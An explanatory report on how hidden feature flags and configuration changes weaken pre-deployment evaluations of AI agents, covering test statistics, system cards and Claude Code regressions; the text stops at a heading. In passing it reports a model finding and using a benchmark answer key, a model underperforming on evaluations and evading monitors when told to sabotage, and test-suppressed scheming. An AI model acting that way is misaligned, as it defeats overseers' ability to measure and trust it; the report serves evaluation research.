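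| System | One | Two | Three | Four | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 5 |

Testing all pairs would therefore have found between 53% and 97% of these faults. The lowest figure comes from errors that researchers planted in the program, while the others come from faults that arose naturally. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering four to six conditions at a time, though this does not guarantee finding every defect.

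The numbers could be too optimistic, because they include only faults that somebody noticed and could explain. Of 342 medical device recalls, only 109 had enough detail for the researchers to count the conditions. A fault that needs seven unusual settings may happen so rarely that nobody works out its cause. There is also an error in the other direction, because some browser and server reports were ambiguous and the researchers assumed more conditions rather than fewer in those cases, as Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo noted in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004).

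Studies of program options also suggest that most options do not interact with each other. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues report that Meinicke and colleagues traced eight small and medium-sized programs and found far fewer interactions than the number of combinations would allow.

The conditions in the NIST table include inputs as well as settings. If an agent deletes the wrong files only when memory is on, confirmations are off and a folder name contains a space, the fault has three conditions, but only two of them are flags. A covering array of flags will include a test with memory on and confirmations off, but the tester still needs a task with such a folder.

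On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff's own use of the product. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. To see the bug, a tester would have needed an idle session and a configuration in which the display change did not hide it.

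### Why the method carries over only in part

In ordinary software, a faulty combination usually fails every time, so one run per configuration is enough. Knight Capital's eighth server, for example, started the old code whenever it received the flag. But an AI agent may do the same task safely once and dangerously the next time, so each configuration needs more than one run.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A test with a single answer per request would have missed nearly all of these requests.

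Flags may also each change an agent's failure rate by a small amount. Suppose ten flags each add 0.02 percentage points to the rate of destructive mistakes. No pair causes the problem, and a tester would struggle to detect the effect of any single flag, but together they add 0.2 points. The NIST data cannot rule this out for agents, because they are counts of the conditions that trigger a definite failure.

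Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo themselves doubted that the method would work as well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. Agents fit that description, since each step depends on what the model has already read and done.

A covering array is still a good way to choose configurations for an agent. In the nine-configuration design, each flag is on in four configurations and off in five, so an evaluator can compare failure rates with the flag on and off across thousands of runs. But nine configurations cannot separate the effects of 44 flags. If a configuration does badly, the evaluator has to switch its flags back a few at a time to find the cause.

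### What a clean test can show

The arithmetic for rare faults in live experiments also applies to tests without failures. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of independent runs, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs is therefore about 3/*n*. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all *n* runs without a failure.

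Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 2,995 and compares it with eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would complete a 2,100-item suite without a failure 12% of the time, and a 313-prompt suite 73% of the time.

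According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no case of a side effect, and they apply it separately to subgroups. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the upper bound on the seizure rate is 1 in 1,000. If only 300 of them were over 75, the bound for that group is 1 in 100. Configurations are like subgroups, so 3,000 clean runs with memory off do not show what happens with memory on.

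Testing nine configurations with 3,000 runs each takes 27,000 runs. This is feasible, since the 2026 studies of harness effects used between roughly 24,000 and 86,000 runs. Testing the 27 configurations that cover all triples would take 81,000 runs, and testing all 17.6 trillion configurations would take about 53 quadrillion.

Requiring zero failures would also rule out good products. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs in every configuration is ten times better than the target, but it would have only a 7% chance of completing all 27,000 runs without a failure. An evaluator could decide in advance to allow one failure per configuration, but the same bound would then require about 4,750 runs per configuration.

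The runs also have to be independent, which repeated attempts at similar tasks are not. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of runs in each group of related tasks and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1 in 530. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the correlation always makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

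### Getting more from each run

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by deliberately making failures common. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version and draw answers from it. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples.

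The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on written answers rather than on agents using tools. They also found that harmlessly rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A flag that rewrites the system prompt might have a similar effect, so an evaluator cannot assume that an estimate for one prompt holds for another.

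In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query is to produce a dangerous behaviour and track how the highest probability grows as they add queries. They use this growth to predict risks at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. The predictions can cover many more users than the test did, but only users with the configuration that the researchers measured.

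An attack campaign by a skilled tester can also provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In an example by Kaur, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign does not succeed, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would provide in a test to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. Those success rates are invented, and a firm would have to measure its testers' real ones on a system it already knows to be unsafe. A hundred attempts by the same tester, each based on the one before, count as one trial.

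### A bad arm inside a good average

An evaluator could avoid choosing configurations by drawing test runs at random from live traffic. This estimates the product's average failure rate well, but a small, dangerous arm barely changes that average, just as in an A/B test. If 1% of traffic goes to an arm that fails in 5% of runs, and the other 99% fails in 0.1%, the overall rate is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.149%.

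The arm causes a third of the failures, but 3,000 random runs would produce an average of 4.5 failures with it and 3 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Telling the two averages apart reliably would take about 30,000 runs. If the evaluator tested the arm directly, 59 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one failure.

Anthropic had this difficulty in spring 2026. Besides the reasoning bug, it had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort and added a prompt instruction to write less. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and the company at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

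### Are interactions rare?

Firms that run many A/B tests at once have studied whether the tests interfere with each other. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) reports on four products, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For one day per product, the company checked every pair of tests to see whether the effect of one depended on which arm of the other a user was in. It found no interactions in three products. In the fourth, interactions appeared in 1 in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric, and none of them reversed a significant effect.

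This is good evidence that most changes to a mature product can be judged separately. Microsoft acknowledges that it may have missed small interactions, but these matter little to a firm that is only deciding whether to release a feature.

The finding is much weaker evidence about safety. If two tests each take a random 1% of a million users, only about 100 people are in both experimental arms. If the combination made an agent destroy data in 5% of sessions, and each person ran one session, it would cause about five incidents, which would hardly change any product-wide metric. A combination that only helps attackers would cause no incidents until somebody exploited it.

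Safeguards are more likely than page layouts to interact, because firms design them to back each other up. Suppose a confirmation prompt and an automatic reviewer each independently miss 10% of dangerous commands. With both on, 1% get through. Turning either off raises this to 10%, and turning both off raises it to 100%. Two teams could each test removing one safeguard, reasonably relying on the other, without either team testing what happens when both are off.

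Instructions in Claude Code's prompt have also interacted. Anthropic's instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words passed several weeks of internal testing. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the agent's code worse, and a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models. The loss was in quality rather than safety, but the prompt also contains safety instructions. A firm can reasonably rely on Microsoft's finding for changes to colours and menus, but it should test changes to an agent's instructions or safeguards together.

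### Choosing which configurations to test

The easiest way to reduce the number of combinations is to leave out those that users cannot reach. If 20 of the 44 flags are build-time flags set to "false" in the public program, 24 remain and the number of combinations falls from 17.6 trillion to 16.8 million. Some flags work only when another is on, and some cannot be on together. NIST's free ACTS program accepts such rules and leaves the impossible combinations out of its covering arrays, according to Kuhn and colleagues.

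The maker can also look up which combinations its users currently have. A few configurations should account for most of the traffic, because most flags probably have the same value for nearly everyone. If the maker instead turned on each of 44 flags for a random half of five million users, almost every user would have a unique configuration.

Evaluators can also leave cosmetic flags out of testing, but a flag's name or purpose is a poor guide to whether it is cosmetic. For example, the change that hid Claude Code's reasoning bug concerned only the display. It is safer to record everything the model receives and every action the harness permits, with the flag on and off, and to leave the flag out only if the inputs and permitted actions are identical across a varied set of tasks, including long and interrupted ones.

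The flags that change tools, permissions, memory, the model or safeguards deserve the most runs. One flag of each kind gives 32 combinations, and testing each combination 3,000 times takes 96,000 runs. The evaluator can vary the other 39 flags across the same 32 configurations so that every pair of settings among the 44 flags occurs. ACTS can build such mixed arrays, which cover every combination of some flags and only pairs for the rest. Ten safety-relevant flags would give 1,024 combinations, and the evaluator would have to cover those flags three or four at a time instead of all together.

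Traffic should influence how many runs each configuration gets, but it should not be the only factor. If an evaluator divides 30,000 runs in proportion to traffic, a configuration with 1% of users gets 300, and 300 runs without a failure show only that its failure rate is below 1%. Setting a minimum number of runs for every configuration prevents this. If the possible harm is limited, the firm can start a staged rollout after a few hundred runs without a failure, and require thousands before the change reaches everyone.

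Test coverage scores can make a reduced plan look better than it is. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage, including the share of supported models tested, in a geometric mean, so the score is zero if any kind is missing entirely. But a plan that covers half the models and everything else completely still scores 0.87. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, judges a smaller test set by how many known failures it finds. An agent developer could do the same by putting old bugs back into a copy of the product. With Claude Code's reasoning bug, for example, a plan that covered every pair of flags would still miss the bug if no session stayed idle for an hour.

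## What a pre-deployment evaluation supports

However well an evaluator chooses the configurations to test, the results describe only those configurations. To reach a conclusion about the product that people use, the evaluator has to add assumptions, which reports seldom state. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The tested configuration behaved acceptably.
2. The deployed configuration is the same, or differs only in ways that do not affect safety.
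3. The product's users and their tasks resemble those in the test.
4. Therefore, the deployed product behaves acceptably.

Hidden modes mainly undermine premise 2. If a firm uses its server to relax a permission check a week after the test, premise 2 becomes false for every user who gets the change, but the published report stays the same.

### Validity

In measurement theory, a measurement is valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the intended property, and ecological validity concerns whether the test setting is close to real use. Inference validity concerns which claims the results justify.

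Premise 1 depends on construct validity. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, and then found and used the answer key. The score no longer measured only research ability. Premises 2 and 3 depend on ecological validity, which a hidden mode can damage even if the test measures what it should.

An evaluator can also be wrong about which configuration it tested. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Nineteen days later, the company revised the model's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Such an error puts premise 1 in doubt even if nobody has changed the product.

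A new mode can also affect premise 3. On 29 September, OpenAI updated the same card with an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. People are likely to give an always-on agent different work than they give a chatbot, and to watch it less closely.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write a product's behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is the harness and *C* is the setting in which people use it. They imagine two medical services that use the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions directly, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of the model alone cannot distinguish them. Such a test supports a claim about *B* only if *S* and *C* stay fixed or do not affect *B*, which premises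 2 and 3 assume.

This argument proves that the same model can behave differently in two products, but not that it usually does. In the better-controlled studies of harness effects, most models' results changed by less than 15 percentage points. Premise 2 may therefore often be roughly true, but a developer still needs evidence for it in their own case.

The same paper examined eleven benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. Such a benchmark would not have detected any harm from the 40-line cap on Claude Code's plans, because the cap affected what users could review.

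Developers sometimes rely on premise 2 openly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that Mythos 5 showed low levels of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and expected similar levels in Fable 5 because they share an underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and there is no obvious reason why these would make it more deceptive. The inference is reasonable, but a few hundred runs of Fable 5 with its own safeguards would have made the inference much stronger.

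OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more parallel computation. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 generally applies the model's results to Pro, but reports separate tests where the extra computation could materially change the risks. This is a better form of premise 2 because it specifies how Pro differs and when that difference calls for separate tests.

### Which claims survive a difference

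Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test conditions minus its rate in ordinary use, on the same tasks. They developed it mainly for models that recognise tests, but the definition does not depend on the cause of the difference, so it also covers differences caused by a hidden mode.

An average over test runs and ordinary sessions cannot show whether a product behaves differently in the two conditions. Suppose one product is safe in every test and unsafe in every ordinary session, while another is safe half the time in both. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of test runs and ordinary sessions, both products score 50%. More runs would make that figure more precise but would not separate the two products. To show the difference, the evaluator has to report the results for each condition separately.

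How much a difference matters also depends on the form of the claim. In OpenAI's test of instructions planted in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, so about 0.21% succeeded. An earlier model resisted 96.23%. The table shows which claims such a result would support if some users had an untested mode.

| Type of claim | Example | Effect of an untested mode |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An attack on the model can succeed | None, because the test found a case |
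| Upper bound | Attacks succeed no more often in the product than in the test | The claim holds only if attacks were at least as easy in the test as in the mode |
| Prevalence | Attacks on the product succeed 0.21% of the time | The true rate could be higher or lower |
| Threshold | Attacks on the product succeed less than 1% of the time | The claim may be false despite the good result |

A claim that a rate is below a limit fails when the increase missed by the test is larger than the margin between the measured rate and the limit. In an example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a test finds scheming in 5% of cases and the limit is 10%. If the test conditions suppress scheming by 20 points, the rate in use is 25%. In the attack example, 0.21% is only 0.79 points below the 1% limit. Switching whole harnesses often changed attack success rates by far more than that. A single flag may change them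 much less, but even a small increase could exceed this margin.

### Testing for maximum ability

Developers have a strong reply to the problem of untested modes. They can remove a model's safeguards, give it good tools and try to elicit its most dangerous performance. If it still cannot carry out a serious attack, they argue, it could not do so in the more restricted product, whichever feature flags are on.

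Much testing of dangerous abilities follows this reasoning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to avoid underestimating a model's full abilities as a common feature of developers' policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels by what a model could do without additional mitigations.

A pre-deployment evaluation gives an upper bound on the model's ability in the product if everything that helps the model there was also available in the test and the evaluators obtained the model's best performance.

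The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test was permissive because the models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

This shows that the models can break into a hardened network under those conditions, and no later change to a product can make that result false. The result does not show how often they would succeed with safeguards on or against defenders who respond, or how often an agent doing ordinary office work would break into a system nobody had asked it to attack.

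The upper-bound argument matters more for a model that fails. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised the network. If it failed without safeguards, it would very probably fail the same task with them. But if a product has a flag that lets the model start 100 helper agents or gives it a new scanning tool, the failure doesn't set an upper bound on what the model can do in that product unless the test included those features too.

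The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, provides the best evidence for testing with safeguards removed. It covers several variants of one model checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Some variants had the full production safeguards. Others lacked the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous biological requests, and one had no biological safeguards.

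One set of requests asked for help evading the screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders. Every variant with production safeguards refused all of them. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1%, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without classifiers.

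An evaluator who tested only the production configuration would have seen a perfect score before and after the repair. The missing layer mattered because, as SecureBio notes, attackers may get around the classifiers and OpenAI may disable them for trusted users. A single test without the classifiers therefore provided evidence about every mode in which they are off or fail.

The condition that evaluators obtain the model's best performance is harder to check. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on evaluations, the model could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. This makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability, although the tests do not show that the model underperforms without being instructed to.

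A safeguard can also lower a score without the evaluator's knowledge. Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that made it less effective on requests to help develop frontier language models. In the original wording, which a reader quoted in an online discussion of the *System Card*, the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". An outside researcher measuring the public model's ability in AI research might have mistaken a reduced score for the model's maximum. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the description to say that a safeguard passes such requests to an Opus model.

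Evaluators could make the upper bound cover more configurations by testing one with every tool and permission that any flag can add. This would take far less work than testing every combination. The result would not be a strict bound, because extra tools can also make a model perform worse, as one chemistry harness did with GPT-5.2. A sensible evaluator would test both the simplest and the fullest configurations and use the higher score.

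Better tools and fewer restrictions usually increase a model's abilities, but no similar rule predicts tendencies such as carelessness, flattery or exceeding instructions. Strong instructions to review an answer made models score worse on a bias test and better on a truthfulness test. A model might behave well with its safeguards removed and worse with a production prompt that urges it to finish the job. An evaluator therefore cannot choose a "worst" configuration for tendencies in advance and has to test the configurations that users have.

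### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that reduced the quality of its work, although each had been through some testing. The account Anthropic published on 23 April did not report a safety failure, but it is unusually detailed about how the company's tests missed the problems.

| | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Shorter text |
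|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4 March | 26 March | 16 April |
| Reversed or fixed | 7 April | 10 April | 20 April |
| Models affected | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| Result of checks before release | Slightly lower intelligence, much less delay | No fault found | No decline found |

The first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The company explained the new default in a message inside the product, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and it eventually reversed the change.

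These tests measured the effect correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much intelligence its users would give up for speed. The mistake was therefore in the word "acceptably" in premise 1. Most users kept Anthropic's default setting even when they could change it, so an evaluator should treat a default as the configuration most users have.

The 26 March change introduced the bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning after a long pause. If a user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Each request also missed the cache, which stores text the model has already processed. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

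The message-queue experiment that made the bug harder to reproduce ran only inside Anthropic, so staff and customers had different configurations. The display change hid the bug even when Anthropic tested the public build. Premise 2 therefore failed, and premise 3 also failed if the tests did not include enough long, interrupted sessions.

Later, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer to see whether a better review would have caught the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given access to all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. Review is easier when the reviewer already knows there is a bug to find, but this test at least used the real one.

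On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. The release included the 25-word limit on text between tool calls, and a limit of 100 words on final answers unless a task needed more. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. It then removed the instruction. Premise 1 had seemed true only because the original set of evaluations was too narrow.

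Between 26 March and 7 April the changes overlapped, so a user could have medium or high effort, and a session with or without the bug. Neither staff's own use nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

Anthropic promised several remedies:

- More staff would use the exact public build, in place of the version for testing new features.
- The company would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue to test the effect of individual lines.
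- It would restrict instructions written for one model to that model.
- Changes that might reduce intelligence would get a longer trial period, wider evaluations and a gradual rollout.

The first remedy addresses premise 2 directly, and the prompt evaluations make premise 1 more reliable. But the 26 March bug was in the code that manages the model's context, so a rule about system prompts would not have caught it. The longer trials are promised for changes that could reduce intelligence, so a change that made the agent easier to attack without making it less capable would need a separate rule to trigger one.

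A loss of safety may be harder to notice than a loss of quality. Customers complained about Claude Code because they ran into its mistakes in their daily work, and Anthropic says their reports and reproducible examples helped it find the faults. Such complaints would not have revealed that an agent had become easier to attack.

A loss of safety can take fewer tests to detect than an equal drop in task performance. If a new version passes 67% of tasks instead of 70%, a firm needs about 3,800 independent tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the attack success rate rises from 1% to 4%, also three points, about 420 attacks per version are enough, because the results vary less when most attacks fail. Cost would not be a good reason to skip such a test after a change of prompt.

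The lost reasoning could also have affected safety more directly. An agent might conclude early in a session that a folder contains the only copy of a customer's data and decide not to touch it. If the program deletes that reasoning, the agent may later treat the folder as disposable. Anthropic reported no such case, but a safety evaluation of long sessions would have to cover that possibility.

### What system cards say about configuration

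Recent system cards describe safeguards in more detail than other parts of a configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them two configurations of one model, with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's announcement of the current versions, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes them the same way. It also describes an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly.

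Developers differ in how they document changes after release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may revise the card, for example to add evaluations when it improves the model. OpenAI has published separate documents for some updates, including *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) is an early example of a separate card for a product with new tools. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 within two days, according to the card's change log.

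The table gives examples of what these documents state about each part of a configuration.

| Part | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Model version | OpenAI: scores for older models in the GPT-6 Astra card may come from later versions than the ones tested at launch |
| Tools | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent has a visual browser, a terminal with limited network access and connections to outside data |
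| Reasoning effort | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 did best on one business simulation at high effort, not at maximum effort as first published |
| Safeguards | OpenAI: the main tests of harmful requests to GPT-6 Astra ran without system-level safeguards, while the tests for users under 18 had those users' protections on |
| Later changes | Google DeepMind: the card may change when the company improves or revises the model |

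OpenAI's note about older models implies that two cards can give different scores for a model with the same name because the company updated it in between. A reader who compares a new model with an old one may therefore be comparing it with a version of the old model released after that model's card.

Reporting the correct effort level matters for the same reason. Someone who tried to reproduce Anthropic's result at maximum effort would have used the wrong configuration and might have concluded that the model had changed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, because readers could not otherwise have found the error.

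OpenAI's tests without system-level safeguards measure whether the model itself behaves well. They do not estimate how often ChatGPT users get harmful answers, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are not representative because it chose difficult cases. The company also explains that its results on attempts to get past the model's refusals cover only one layer of protection. A critic who quoted these figures as the product's failure rate would make the same mistake as a developer who quoted a good score for a product whose safeguards differ from those tested.

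The timing of disclosure also varies. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve its responses to people in distress, and published the addendum with its safety evaluations 24 days later, on 27 October. The company reported that the change reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, so the delay probably harmed nobody. But an update that made responses worse would also have been in use for 24 days before readers could compare the versions.

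Changes to a harness fit less well into a document about a model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness in Codex so that the agent could operate a computer faster. A test of Astra in the old harness would cover a combination that customers may hardly have used. By the end of September, the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card had six entries, which concern evaluations, additional models and dots. None records a change to a flag or a default setting in Codex.

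A system card can list the harness version and flag values used in its agent tests, though it could not reasonably list every flag in every product that uses the model. A product's changelog can record later changes that affect safety, and readers could then compare the two. Readers who have only the model's name have to assume premise 2.

### Reviews before release

OpenAI also tries to control risks before a model reaches customers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes measures for three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

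Having staff use a model first is valuable because it shows how the model handles real work before customers are exposed to it. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then restricted access for an initial period. It estimated the model's behaviour from a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

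This is better evidence about coding work than artificial puzzles would be. It still depends on premise 3, because OpenAI's engineers may give Codex different tasks than a small firm or a student would. It also depends on premise 2 if staff have a different build, as they did at Anthropic.

A review held only when a model moves to a new stage will also miss changes within a stage. If a firm turns on long-term memory for 5% of customers a month after launch, the model stays in the same stage and no review takes place. To catch such a change, the firm would need another trigger for review, such as any change to the agent's tools, permissions or memory.

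Monitoring can cover part of this gap. OpenAI monitors all uses of Astra in which the model operates tools, including those of outside customers. Unlike a pre-release test, a monitor covers the configuration each customer actually has, even if nobody told the safety team about it. But it can act only on misbehaviour it detects, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to carry out sabotage. Relying on monitoring also means that the first failures will occur in customers' sessions.

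### When offline tests predict live results

Product teams face a similar problem when they decide whether a good result on an offline test, which uses prepared tasks, is enough to justify releasing a change. Offline tests take hours, whereas A/B tests often take days or weeks. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, an article on Spotify's engineering blog, Schultzberg examines when a team could skip the A/B test and still limit the risk of harming users.

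To estimate how likely a new change is to do harm given its offline result, the team needs a record of each past change's effect offline and on live users. Schultzberg measures how strongly the two effects are related by *R*², the share of variation in live effects that offline effects explain.

Random error makes this relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true *R*² is 60%, but a simple calculation gives 24%. If the errors are independent, the observed *R*² equals the true *R*² multiplied by the reliability of each measurement. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. Reliabilities of 80% offline and 50% live would produce this gap, since 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

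Even a true *R*² of 60% leaves considerable risk. Suppose live effects are normally distributed around zero and a change scores one standard deviation above average offline. The chance that it harms the live result is then about 11%. A team that believed the 24% figure would estimate about 29%, and might run an A/B test it did not need. With an average offline score, the chance of harm is 50% at either *R*².

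Schultzberg's method requires strong assumptions. New changes must come from the same class as past ones, so that the old relationship still applies. If a language model grades the answers, its errors must not depend on which version produced the answers. Both assumptions could fail for a hidden mode. For example, a record of 200 changes to the wording of recommendations would do little to predict the effect of a flag that lets an agent delete files without asking.

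The method is also hard to apply to severe harm. A team can measure a live effect on ratings or listening time for almost every change, but most A/B tests will record no destroyed data or successful attacks in either arm. The team then has no variation in live results to compare with the offline results. Agreement between offline and live results can also be misleading. Before the GPT-4o update, the offline tests and the A/B test both looked good, but neither measured sycophancy.

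A firm might instead argue that its product is safe because few incidents have been reported in use. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use self-driving cars to explain what is wrong with such arguments. California required companies to report disengagements, which are occasions when a car being tested stopped driving itself or its driver took over. People used these reports to compare companies, although the companies had chosen different routes, vehicles and conditions. The state had designed the reports to describe each company's testing, not to rank the companies.

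Another weakness of national crash reports is that they omit the distance driven. A company with more cars on the road can have more crashes even if each car is safer. One study of Waymo's driverless cars avoided this problem by measuring crashes over 7.14 million miles and comparing the crash rate with that of human drivers. Its conclusions still apply only to similar places and road conditions. Lin and colleagues argue that the conditions of use are part of a safety claim rather than a qualification to add afterwards.

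For an agent, those conditions include the configuration. Ten incidents with memory on and ten with memory off would suggest equal safety only if the two groups had done similar amounts of similar work. If memory was on in 1% of sessions, the incident rate was 99 times higher with memory on than with it off. To calculate this, a firm has to record the flag values for every session, including those without incidents. Outsiders who collect reports of failures usually have neither the flag values nor the number of sessions.

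## How outsiders can detect hidden variation

Outside researchers who cannot get flag values from the maker can still look for their effects by comparing what different accounts receive, testing whether a model's answers have changed, and examining the installed program. These methods can often show that a product behaves differently for two users or on two dates. They seldom show what the maker changed, and they can miss an experiment on a small or carefully chosen group.

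### Paired accounts

In the simplest method, an auditor sends the same requests at the same time from two accounts with the same plan, settings and location, then compares the results. Any difference comes either from chance or from something the maker assigns by account, such as an arm of an A/B test.

Researchers developed this method to study web search. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) extended a 2013 paper on how far search engines tailor results to each user. The researchers ran identical queries from accounts that differed in one feature, and used matching control accounts to measure noise. Even matching accounts could get different results, because search engines update their indexes, answer from different data centres and run A/B tests. An earlier search could also affect the next one. When the researchers searched from Boston for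 "hawaii" and then for a clothing retailer, Google included results about the retailer in Hawaii.

After allowing for this noise, Hannák and colleagues found that personalisation changed 11.7% of Google results for 200 recruited users and 15.8% of Bing results for 100 others. They then created their own accounts and varied the profile, browser, search history and clicks. Only logging in and the IP address, which indicates a user's location, had a measurable effect. They may have missed other causes because the invented accounts lacked the years of history in real people's accounts.

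In that study, A/B tests were noise to subtract, whereas an auditor of hidden modes wants to find them. An AI agent can answer the same account differently each time, so the auditor has to repeat each request many times from each account. An A/B test keeps each user in one arm, so two accounts in different arms should differ from each other more than either varies between its own runs. Suppose the agent asks before deleting a folder in 48 of 50 runs from one account and 30 of 50 from the other. If both accounts had the same configuration, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

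Comparing paired accounts cannot reveal a change that every account receives. To detect such a change, the auditor has to compare today's answers with older ones or with a trusted copy of the model. Comparing paired accounts can also fail to reveal a mode that the maker reassigns for each session, because both accounts then get the same mix of modes.

### Two-sample tests

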